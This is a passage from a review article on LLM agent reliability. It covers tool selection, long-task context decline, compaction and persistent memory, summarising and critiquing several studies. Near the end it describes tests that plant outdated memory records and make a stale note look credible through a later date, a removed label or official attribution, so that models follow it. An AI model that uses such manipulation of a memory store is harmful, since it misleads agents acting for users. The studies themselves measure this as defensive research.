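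Li also varied how similar the skills were while keeping the library at 20 entries. With 20 distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. With ten skills and one similar competitor for each, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. When Li added a second competitor for each skill, which brought the library to 30 entries, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

Similarity therefore matters even in a small library. This experiment had no library with more than 20 distinct skills, so we can't tell whether size matters without similarity. It is also unclear how many of the errors would have hurt a user. The competing skills shown in the appendix are near-synonyms, although Li writes that competitors perform different operations, such as an average instead of a sum. For example, the competitors of "Calculate Sum" are "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers". A model that picks any of these will return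 the right total, but Li would count two of the three choices as wrong. Random guessing among them scores 33%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 37%.

Li also varied the length of the instructions in the prompt, from about 30 to about 300 tokens per skill. With 150 skills, this raised the total from roughly 4,500 to 45,000 tokens but made no clear difference to accuracy. This suggests that length alone did little harm in these tests, though Li concedes that the longer instructions may have been too easy to ignore.

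Newer models also lose accuracy as the list grows, but at different list sizes. Qwen3.6-plus chose correctly 78% of the time from 640 tools, whereas Li's older models managed about 20% from 200 skills. The tasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone. In the office catalogue, the rate of decline for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed at 40 to 60 services, or roughly 200 to 300 tools. That is well above the 84 to 92 skills at which Li's models had lost half their accuracy.

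A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 66.3%, higher than GPT-5.4, but lost 20 points, compared with GPT-5.4's 16. Gillespie and Perry also ran tests on 1,435 real requests, for which three linguists had labelled the valid tools. With the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 scored 27.9%, lower than the 36.2% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.1. None of these models is still its developer's strongest, so the drop may be smaller today.

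### Shown and chosen

The obvious remedy is to show the model only a few likely tools, which leaves fewer wrong ones to choose from but makes it more likely that the right one is missing. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* For each of 120 requests, a keyword search ranked 370 tools, and the model had to pick one from the top of the ranking. Some lists had a fixed length. For the others, a small trained program went down the ranking and set the cutoff for each request.

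| Tools shown | Right tool is shown | Right tool is chosen, if shown | Right tool is shown and chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The search ranked the right tool first for 78 requests. With only that tool on the list, the model got all 78 right. With five tools on the list, the extra tools distracted it on four of those requests, so it got 74 right. The longer list also contained the right tool for 23 more requests, and the model chose it for 14 of them, so the total correct rose from 78 to 88. For the remaining 19 requests, the right tool ranked sixth or lower, so it was on neither list.

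Repantis and colleagues argue that adaptive lists help the model choose, because when the right tool was listed, the model picked it 93.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 87.1% with five-tool lists. But these percentages cover different requests. A short list includes the right tool mainly when the search has ranked it near the top, and those requests tend to be easier. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, the adaptive lists included it 62.3% of the time and the model chose it 76.8% of those times, so it got 48% of these requests right. With five tools, it got 61% right. Across all 120 requests, the two methods differed by only two correct answers, so the advantage of adaptive lists is that they do nearly as well with less than half the tools.

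Any search looks better if it is allowed to return more tools, and one that returns everything never misses. To correct for this, Repantis and colleagues compare the search with random selection:

bits over random = log₂(share of requests for which the right tool is shown ÷ share expected from a random list of the same length)

A random list of five tools out of 370 would contain the right one 1.35% of the time. The search included the right tool 84.2% of the time, which is 62 times as often, a gain of 6.0 bits (log₂ 62). Showing all 370 tools gives a gain of zero bits, because a random list of 370 would also contain the right tool.

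Developers can use the measure to detect a search that succeeds only because it returns so many tools, but not to decide how many tools to show the model. The one-tool list scores 7.9 bits, well above the five-tool list, even though the model chose correctly less often with one tool.

*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to make a stronger claim. Its example is an agent with 58 tools, four of which suit the task. A perfect search scores about 1.7 bits if it returns five tools and about 0.3 if it returns 20. Showing the agent all 58 tools gives a score of zero. The paper calls this a collapse and links it to reports of agents choosing the wrong tool. But the measure is defined so that showing every tool always scores zero, whatever the model does with the list, and the paper leaves tests with real agents to future work.

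### Retrieving, grouping and merging tools

Retrieval usually works by turning the request and each tool description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and showing the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. Gillespie and Perry compared this with several alternatives on the full office catalogue:

| What GPT-5.4 saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| 20 tools found by keyword matching | 32.8% |
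| All 584 tools | 42.1% |
| The tools of services that a model had picked first | 47.9% |
| Tools found by OpenAI's built-in tool search | 50.3% |
| 20 tools found by embeddings | 52.5% |
| Every valid tool, plus random ones to make 20 | 68.8% |

Embeddings raised the score by 10 to 11 points for all three models, and by 10 to 17 points on the real requests. They also cut the share of requests that GPT-5.4 sent entirely to the wrong tools from 31% to 10%. But the search left out every valid tool for 9% of requests, and the model couldn't recover from that. The share of requests with at least one correct tool rose from 69% to 80%, but was only 60% for the real requests.

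The last row of the table shows what a perfect search could achieve, though it is somewhat optimistic because random tools are easier to reject than the similar ones a real search returns. The models also favoured tools near the top of the list, and Gillespie and Perry estimate that the fixed position of the valid tools inflated this kind of result by about 4 points. Even so, the score with a perfect search fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the catalogue grew. Part of that fall comes from the growing number of valid tools, and the rest comes from confusion that better retrieval can't fix.

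The best search method depends on the catalogue. In the office catalogue, where many tools share the same vocabulary, keyword matching did worse than showing every tool. At Alibaba Cloud, where tool names contain the names of products and resources, combining keywords with embeddings worked better than either alone. The combined search ranked the right tool among the top 15 of 3,616 for 98.2% of requests, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone.

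That 15-point improvement in how often the list included the right tool raised the share of correct choices by only 9.5 points, from 72.1% to 81.6%. When the right tool was on the list, Qwen3.6-plus chose it about 87% of the time with embeddings alone and 83% with the combined search. This is probably because the requests for which only the combined search found the right tool were harder, as in the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate test, using a list of 15 tools instead of 372 also cut the tokens used per request from 506,000 to 21,000 and the time from 56 seconds to 6.

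Retrieval can also miss tools when a job takes several steps, because the request may not mention the earlier ones. For example, someone who asks for a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, may first need a network and a subnet. With 3,616 tools, the search returned every tool needed for the earlier steps in only 24.5% of requests. Letting the agent search again as it worked raised this to 56.1%. Li and colleagues reached 100% by working out in advance which tools depend on which and adding the missing ones to the results.

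Another remedy is to have the model choose a category first and then a tool within it. In Li's libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. These gains are hard to interpret because the skills within each category were near-synonyms, so the second choice often had no meaningful right answer. It is also odd that the weaker model scored higher. The example of the second prompt lists the correct skill first, and if the real prompts did the same, a model that tends to pick items near the top of a list would score well.

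The categories in Li's test were also unusually distinct. In the office catalogue, choosing services first worked better than showing all 584 tools but worse than searching for individual tools. The model picked an average of 1.2 services per request, and in 17% of cases it picked no correct service, so it had no valid tool to choose in the next step. Choosing by category therefore works best when the categories are easy to tell apart and the model is allowed to pick more than one.

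Merging similar tools would remove some of the confusion. Li recommends it, and Gillespie and Perry describe *ToolScope* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which merges overlapping tools across a catalogue, as promising, but neither tested merging. It would clearly help with "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", which do the same thing. Gmail and Outlook are harder to merge because a combined email tool would need an argument to specify the account. The model would still have to choose between accounts when it filled in the arguments, and a test of tool selection would not detect a mistake there.

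Better descriptions may not settle such cases either. When Gillespie and Perry added examples, tags and fuller descriptions to the tools, the score for choosing individual tools changed by less than one point. If a user has two email accounts and doesn't say which one to use, the agent has to ask, because the catalogue doesn't contain that information.

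## Does a longer task history make an agent less reliable?

The task history grows as an agent works, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet fell in all four areas, with a sharp drop beyond a certain length. Wang and colleagues measured length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so that a simple job wouldn't count as long just because an agent took 50 actions to do it.

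Suppose that Mei Davis returns ten items in one conversation instead of one. The refund agent might do worse for any of four reasons:

- The text is longer. A model may use its prompt less accurately as the prompt grows, even if nothing in it is confusing.
- The relevant fact is harder to find, because the right order number now sits among nine others.
- The history contains the agent's own mistakes, and the model repeats them.
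- There are more steps to get right, so the chance of a flawless job falls even if each step is as reliable as before.

"Context rot" is the usual name for a loss of performance as the context fills up. The term covers losses caused by longer text, hard-to-find facts and repeated mistakes, but not those caused by the number of steps in the task. These problems need different remedies. If an agent has ten returns to process, deleting old messages shortens the text and removes old mistakes, but it may also remove an order number the agent needs, and it doesn't reduce the number of returns.

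A model can become less accurate when it reads a long document, both because of the length itself and because the relevant facts can be hard to find. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models overlooked facts in the middle of a long text, and lost accuracy when researchers added irrelevant or empty content. An agent also has to read its own earlier mistakes, because it writes much of its task history itself.

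### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Both this turn accuracy and the chance of an error-free run fell as the task went on. If the number of steps were the only problem, turn accuracy would have stayed level. Qwen3-32B, the best of seven open models, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

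To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the number of turns stayed the same and only the errors changed. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so it tends to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

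Larger models performed better than smaller ones over long histories, but not when those histories contained errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added.

Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step before each answer still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Qwen3's reasoning models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the text. Another possible reason they give is that the program removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considers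 each turn afresh. Reasoning also helped models take more steps within one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could add no more than six.

Self-conditioning may matter less today than these results first suggest, because many current agents run on reasoning models. But Sinha and colleagues report this test for only one family of reasoning models, Qwen3, and every turn of the task was the same simple sum.

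Asking the models to verify their previous total before continuing was less successful. Gemma3 models did better at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up the context window. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

As another remedy, Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept adding accurately. The researchers call the improvement significant but plot it without stating its size. The test can't show whether removing errors or shortening the text helped, because showing fewer turns does both.

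### The same steps with more or less history

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, kept the steps the same and changed how they reached the model. Nine models attempted three artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. They had to keep several account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short string. Each task came in three forms:

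- In the natural form, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the full history.
- In the compressed form, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns, but saw only a recent part of the history and a record of the current state.
- In the padded form, it received all the instructions in a single prompt. Despite the name, this form contains no filler text.

Mittal measured how much success declined each time the number of steps doubled. The slopes are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A slope of −0.44 means each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.44), or 0.64. The last column shows how each slope would affect a model that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks.

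| Form | Slope per doubling | Odds multiplied by | Success at 32 steps, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 0.64 | 61% |
| Padded | −0.40 | 0.67 | 65% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 0.50 | 36% |

The natural and padded slopes are too close to tell apart (p = 0.51), although the padded form had a lower success rate than the natural form at every length. The compressed slope is clearly steeper than the natural one (p = 0.000003).

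Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. Success fell about as fast when the agent received all the instructions at once, so the back-and-forth of a conversation did not cause the decline. Shortening the text did not help either, as it should have if length were the problem.

The results are good evidence that this way of cutting the history does harm, but weaker evidence that length is harmless. The compressed form removes information as well as text, so a larger loss from missing facts could hide a benefit from shorter prompts. In the other two forms, the text grows with the number of steps. None of the three forms provides a clean test of length, which would add irrelevant text while keeping the steps and the useful information the same. Thirty-two short instructions are also a very short history compared with a search agent's, which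 can exceed 100,000 tokens.

A fourth task used a real agent loop. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, calling a tool at each one to learn where to go next. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two hops, but none succeeded on more than 33% of attempts with 16. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 100% with four hops to 87% with eight and 13% with 16.

Mittal describes the overall pattern as geometric, meaning that each step carries the same risk of failure. That curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it doesn't fit Qwen2.5-72B here. If the risk were constant, a model that completes eight hops 87% of the time should complete 16 about 76% of the time, and Qwen's score was much lower. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts at each length, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The model probably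 became less reliable at each step as the task went on, as in the running-total experiment. One possible reason is that models followed the required format less closely over time. Across the study, 21% of runs included an output that the program could not read as a valid action, and the share rose with the number of steps.

The study has other weaknesses. Most of the models are small or old, and the commercial ones are GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%, so the projections for real benchmarks are best ignored.

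### Why truncation helped in one study and hurt in the other

Truncation, which deletes the oldest part of the history, helped Gemma3 12B keep a running total but made Mittal's models decline faster. This is probably because the two sets of tasks need different information from the history.

A running total contains everything that matters about the earlier turns, so once the model has it, the old words and answers can only distract. Truncating the history is riskier when the model tracks several account balances, because the final question may concern an account that last changed 20 turns ago. Similarly, truncation may remove the assignment that determines a variable's value. Unless the record of the current state includes these facts, the answer is lost. Truncation also removes the original instructions, so the model can't go back and correct a mistake in the record.

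The refund agent needs only part of its history. After it looks up an order again, it no longer needs the earlier result. But it still needs the record that it confirmed Mei Davis's identity and the list of items she agreed to return.

This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it. Mittal's data could test it, because the string-editing task resembles the running total in that each edit needs only the current string. If missing facts caused the harm, compression should do little damage in that task and much more in the other two. But Mittal gives the slopes only for the three tasks together.

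It is also unclear how much each cause contributes to the decline in real agents. More steps mean more chances to fail, but that doesn't explain why turn accuracy falls. Self-conditioning can explain the fall, and the results with false histories are strong evidence for it, although Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect. Length had almost no effect on the largest models over 100 short turns, but this is weak evidence about an agent that has read hundreds of web pages.

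### Finding the cause in failed runs

A failed run's transcript can help to separate these causes. Wang and colleagues sort failures into seven types, three of which concern the history:

- The agent ignores something that is still in its context. In one example, a user says never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there. Wang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, although the instruction is still in the prompt.
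- The fact is no longer in the context, because the program has cut or summarised the history.
- An early mistake carries over into later steps, as when a table leaves out a filter and every later analysis uses that table.

A developer can tell the first two apart by checking whether the fact was in the prompt when the agent went wrong. Truncating a crowded history might help an agent that overlooks an instruction in it, provided the instruction is kept, but it makes missing facts more common.

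Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the failures in their own tests. It attributed 27.5% to forgotten instructions, missing facts or false assumptions, and the rest to planning errors, misread instructions, problems with the environment or earlier mistakes carried forward. By these labels, lost or ignored text explains at most about a quarter of the failures. But one run can fail for several reasons, and the researchers checked the labels against one person's judgement on only 40 runs. The model and that person agreed closely, scoring 0.84 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but two human experts scored only 0.61 with each other.

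Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like it occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping task, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because an agent can also repeat itself when it fails to find a better approach, and the researchers had no runs with corrected histories for comparison.

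### Giving up in long searches

Xia and colleagues studied agents that search for answers to difficult questions, using four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. They found that the longer a search went on, the less likely it was to succeed. Short failed searches often ended with a confident wrong answer. In longer failed searches, the agent usually gave up or gave a wrong answer it described as uncertain, long before the context window was full. GLM-4.7 did one or the other in 58.2% of its searches on BrowseComp, a set of hard web questions.

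Harder questions lead to longer searches, so length may only be a sign of difficulty. To check, Xia and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Failed searches on these questions often ended the same way, which suggests that the agent stopped too soon.

They also had a language model label the steps in which an agent repeated failed attempts or made no progress. Among searches of similar length, those with more of these steps were generally more likely to end with the agent giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. Among searches with a similar share of these steps, longer ones were more likely to end that way. This fits the idea that a record of failure leads to more failure, but it doesn't establish cause, because the researchers did not insert failures into otherwise identical searches.

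Telling the agent to keep going had almost no effect. With up to two such prompts per search, the rate for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the history worked better. Xia and colleagues tried seven methods that summarise old material, delete it, or give parts of the search to a sub-agent with a fresh context. Every method raised accuracy for both Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, by about 5 to 10 points averaged over three benchmarks.

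The agents also made many more tool calls with these methods. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 averaged 28 calls without any of them and 46 to 66 with them. To allow for this, Xia and colleagues let the plain agent try each question several times, discarded attempts that ended in doubt, and took a majority vote. With the same number of tool calls, the plain agent matched or beat the best method on the benchmark where giving up was least common. On the other two benchmarks, the methods that shorten the history still did better.

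Shortening the history earlier can also replace one kind of failure with another. When the program summarised Qwen3.5's history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, the share of BrowseComp searches in which the agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer fell from 20.2% to 2.4%. But the share that ended without any answer, mostly because the agent ran out of turns, rose from 16.0% to 38.0%. Accuracy barely changed, from 45.0% to 46.6%.

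### How compaction works

Compaction replaces old history with a summary instead of simply deleting it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, describe a typical version:

1. The agent works as usual, and the program checks the size of the history. A common rule is to compact when it fills 30% of the context window.
2. When the history reaches that size, the program adds an instruction to the end, asking for a summary.
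3. The model reads the whole history once more and writes the summary.
4. The program deletes the history and builds a new prompt from the original task and the summary.
5. The agent continues from there. If the summary left something out, the agent has to find it again or do without it.

In the search experiments, the history was 20 to 80 times as long as the summary. A summary this short makes later calls much cheaper, but the model must leave out nearly everything to write it.

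Compaction can also fail for a technical reason, because the summary has to fit in the context window along with the history it will replace. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained an agent to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. In one training run, the space available did not match the length of summary the program requested, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The program then kept only a short fragment of the history. The agent repeated work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts ran out of time.

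The run still produced results and rewards, so the fault did not stop training. Yang and colleagues give no success rate for it and no comparison with a run whose summaries worked, so how much the fault reduced task completion is unknown. The number of turns alone would not have revealed the problem either, because in their main training run it rose from about 10 to 21 while the agent got better. They recommend checking what the agent still remembers after compaction before changing the rewards to discourage long runs.

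A successful summary can do harm too. Li and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model work on olympiad maths problems, with 12 summaries at fixed intervals. Its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so 40.4% of these changes were for the worse. Some might have happened without a summary, since a model can also abandon a correct answer as it keeps working. If the program had skipped the summary whenever the current answer was right, accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4%. A real program couldn't do this without knowing the answers, but the gap shows how much the timing of summaries could matter.

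### Should the agent decide when to compact?

An agent's own judgment is a better guide than a token count to whether it has just finished a subtask or is in the middle of one. But Li and colleagues found that agents used this freedom poorly without guidance. The table shows average accuracy for GLM-4.7-Flash on three search benchmarks, with 150 questions from each.

| When the agent compacted | Accuracy | Cost per question |
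|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.6% | $0.13 |
| At 30% of the context window | 41.5% | $0.05 |
| Whenever the model chose | 41.0% | Not given |
| When the model judged that a checklist was met | 46.4% | $0.07 |

In the checklist version, the program asks the model at regular intervals whether to compact the history. The model should agree if it has resolved a subtask or is nearing an answer, and refuse if it is stuck or partway through a line of reasoning. It must quote the history to support its decision. If it refuses, the program deletes the question and the reply from the history.

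The checklist also beat fixed compaction with two larger models, by 4.6 points for MiniMax-M2.5 and 4.5 for MiMo-V2-Flash. In the search results, it cost less than never compacting, but with two of the three models it cost more than fixed compaction, although Li and colleagues present it as much cheaper. The model that chose freely had neither the checklist nor a regular reminder to consider compacting, so part of the 5.4-point gain over free choice may come from the reminder.

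Xia and colleagues tried a different signal, using a program that summarised the history when at least half of the recent steps showed no progress, which is when Li and colleagues' checklist advises against compacting. Average accuracy was the same as when summarising at a fixed length for Qwen3.5 (59.3%) and almost the same for GLM-4.7 (60.3% against 60.4%). Timing summaries by what the agent is doing therefore doesn't necessarily help. Whether it helps may depend on the moment chosen, but the two studies used different models and settings, so they don't show which moment is best.

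The choice also depends on the model. In one of Xia and colleagues' seven methods, the agent decides when to give a subtask to a sub-agent, which works in a fresh context and returns only a summary. This was the best method for Qwen3.5, at 64.9%, and the worst for GLM-4.7, at 57.5%, though still better than leaving the history alone. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent. If they are right, stronger models may need less guidance about when to compact their history. Li and colleagues raise the same possibility for the leading commercial models, which they did not test.

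## Does memory kept between tasks help or harm an agent?

The summary that compaction produces disappears when the task ends. Persistent memory remains, so an agent can use what it learned last month, but it can also repeat last month's mistakes. Suppose that Mei Davis tells the refund agent in March that she has moved, and gives it another new address in June. In July she asks the shop to send a replacement bottle to her home. The agent can get this wrong at four points:

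1. Writing. In March, a program has to turn the conversation into a stored record. It may drop the flat number or save nothing at all.
2. Updating. In June, the new address should replace the old one, but many systems just add it to the store. A note about her nearest collection point is now wrong too.
3. Retrieval. In July, a search looks for records related to her request. The two addresses match it equally well, so the search may return only the March one, or another customer's.
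4. Use. The June address reaches the prompt, but the March one may be there as well, and the model picks that.

### What memory adds when a task depends on it

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks that depend on earlier conversations, whereas Son and colleagues tested memory on unconnected questions. The conversations are short and come in series of four to six, set in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one conversation, the user states a fact, such as a new address or an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. The agent needs that fact in a later conversation, and a program has checked that the agent can find it only in memory.

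They compared an agent without memory to five memory systems:

- full replay, which puts the transcripts of all earlier conversations in the prompt
- retrieval, which finds related passages by their embeddings
- a running summary, which a model rewrites after each conversation
- a fact store, in which a model extracts facts and a new value overwrites the old one
- a hybrid of the fact store and retrieval

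Without memory, the agent completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that needed no earlier fact and none of those that did. Every memory system raised the success rate on tasks that needed one earlier fact by 55 to 100 percentage points. The gain is this large because those tasks are impossible without memory, so it doesn't predict how much memory would help a shop where most customers write only once.

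Memory also helped over much longer histories. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated users who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter, with almost 2,000 conversations per user in a quarter. Six agents with memory systems answered questions using GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.2, instead read as much of the history as their context windows could hold. On recall questions, the memory agents averaged about 40 out of 100 and the stronger models about 22. The memory agents also led on questions that require combining several facts, but they scored only 9, against 4 or 5 for the stronger models. They did slightly worse on recommendations, scoring 46 against 48 to 51, perhaps because a model can often guess a user's tastes from recent conversations.

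Memory was cheap in the tests by Mishra and Mishra. In each domain, the most economical system cost 0.015 to 0.03 cents per additional success, while full replay cost 0.06 to 0.08 cents. They conclude that full replay is never economical. However, a misdirected parcel costs a shop far more than either amount, and full replay succeeded every time on changed facts in their main comparison of three models. It may well be the best choice for a customer with a short history, but its cost rises with every conversation, and no series in this study had more than six conversations.

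### When the fact has changed

Good and bad memory systems score almost the same on tasks that depend on a single unchanging fact. In the hardest tasks, the user changes the fact in a later conversation, as Mei Davis did in June, and the agent has to act on the latest value. The table shows average success across the three domains, with the lowest and highest domain results in brackets.

| Memory system | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
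|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 72% (30–95) | 58% (45–70) | 48% (37–70) |
| Running summary | 100% | 97% (90–100) | 93% (80–100) |
| Fact store | 90% (70–100) | 97% (90–100) | 91% (90–93) |

Retrieval did worst with every model because it returns old and new values together, without dates. The fact store and the summary replace the old value when a new one arrives. Full replay keeps both, but in the order the user gave them. Adding retrieval to the fact store lowered its success rate because retrieval brought the old values back. With GPT-4.1-mini, this hybrid succeeded on 50% to 80% of these tasks, depending on the domain, compared with 75% to 100% for the fact store alone.

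Retrieval was also the least predictable system. In three repeats of the customer-support test with newly generated tasks, its success rates were 45%, 90% and 75%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 75% of tasks with retrieval and 100% with either the summary or the fact store.

Most failures with retrieval happened after the search had found the current value. With GPT-4.1-mini, that value was in the prompt in 55 episodes, and the agent did not act on it in 25 of them, which Mishra and Mishra call an ignore rate of 0.45. The success rates imply about 60 episodes in total, of which 30 succeeded, so roughly five failures came from the search missing the value.

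"Ignore" is a loose word here, because in the transcripts the agent often had both values in front of it and chose the old one, averaged the two or asked the user. The figure covers only changed facts, for one model and one memory system, so it doesn't mean that agents ignore nearly half of everything they retrieve. With 55 episodes, the margin of error is at least 13 percentage points either way. The true rate may also be lower, because the program that checked whether the agent had used a value missed some values that the agent had reformatted. With full replay, when a task needed several facts, the agent also left at least one unused in up to half of the episodes in some domains.

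An agent may also have a good reason not to act. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of the changed-fact tasks in customer support with full replay, while the other models succeeded every time. It quoted the right refund but declined to pay it, because the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". A customer who talks an agent into a larger refund over several conversations leaves the same record, so a shop might prefer this caution even though the test counts it as a failure.

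Mishra and Mishra planted outdated records in the customer-support stores to measure the harm they cause. At the higher of two rates, 30%, the hybrid lost 25 points, the only loss that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fact store lost 20 points. An earlier version of the fact store, which extracted facts with fixed patterns instead of a model, had lost no more than 5 points because the patterns rejected many of the planted records. But someone had to write those patterns by hand for each domain. When a model replaced the patterns, it missed facts about IT systems, and success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%. How a program writes to memory can matter as much as the type of memory.

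### What makes a model follow an old record

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When an outdated note was the only information in the prompt, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the models had no way to tell that the note was out of date.

Their other test is more informative because the prompt also contains the current value from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar entry lists a meeting in Room B while an old note lists Room A. When the old note was plain, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the other three almost never did. The researchers then made the note look more credible in several steps. At the last step, the four models, from smallest to largest, followed it 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time.

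To find out which feature misled the models, they varied four of them in every combination:

- Dating the old note later than the current entry raised the share of wrong answers by 52 and 56 points in the two larger models, and by 26 and 15 points in the smaller ones. A difference of one day was enough.
- Removing the label that marked the text as a saved note added 23 to 39 points.
- Attributing the note to an official source added only 11 to 14 points.
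- Putting the note first added 22 points in the smallest model but subtracted 11 to 14 in the larger two. Llama models did not show this reversal.

The larger models were better at reading dates, which may be why a false date misled them more. Following the later of two records is usually right, but it is risky when the memory system produces false dates, for example by dating a record by the day the system last rewrote the text rather than the day the customer gave the information. Keeping the label on the note removed the effect of the later date.

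Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of presenting the conflict. The table shows how often each model chose the current value.

| What the model saw | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both values, with source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Only the current value | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the old value before the model sees it worked best at every model size tested, which is consistent with the fact store's good results. Telling the model to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse. The problem extends beyond memory, since the three smaller models followed the same wrong text more often when the prompt presented it as a document rather than as memory.

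These models are much smaller than those in most commercial agents, and they read fixed prompts rather than calling tools. Letting a model reason before it answered did not help, but the researchers tried this only when the old note was the only source, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a model choose between two values.

Removing the old value is harder when other records depend on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user whose move from Sydney to San Francisco also invalidates saved restaurant tips and assumptions about the commute. Their system links each record to those that depend on it. When a record changes, the system follows the links and downgrades the dependent records, but it deletes nothing, because the user may later ask where they used to live. On 300 test questions, the system gave 3 wrong answers with this step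 and 11 without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The benchmark supplied the links. In a real memory store, a program would have to infer that Mei Davis's collection point depends on her address.

### Measuring decline over many sessions

As a memory store grows, it holds more outdated records for an agent to find. Uddin and colleagues score whether an answer contains the right information, then subtract a penalty if it also relies on information that the user has changed or withdrawn. The penalty reduced the memory agents' scores by about an eighth after a week of conversations and by more than a quarter after three months. When the researchers examined 75 wrong answers from the best agents, however, they attributed 50 to searches that found only some of the relevant records and only 16 to outdated memories, all of them in recommendations.

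Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to show which part of a memory system causes such a decline. Its main test consists of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all. Users state facts, change some of them and mention similar ones, such as another person's budget. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers questions, and a program compares its answers with a key. The benchmark measures four kinds of loss:

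- "compression", the share of facts that are no longer in the memory at the end
- "interference", the drop in accuracy on facts that are still there
- "revision", the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value
- "maintenance", the extra facts lost when a different model takes over the memory at session 30, compared with a run without the switch

The table gives the first three for five of the ten memory systems. In each cell, the first figure is for GPT-4o-mini and the second for GPT-6-luna, a much newer model.

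| Memory system | Facts lost | Accuracy drop on stored facts (points) | Old value given |
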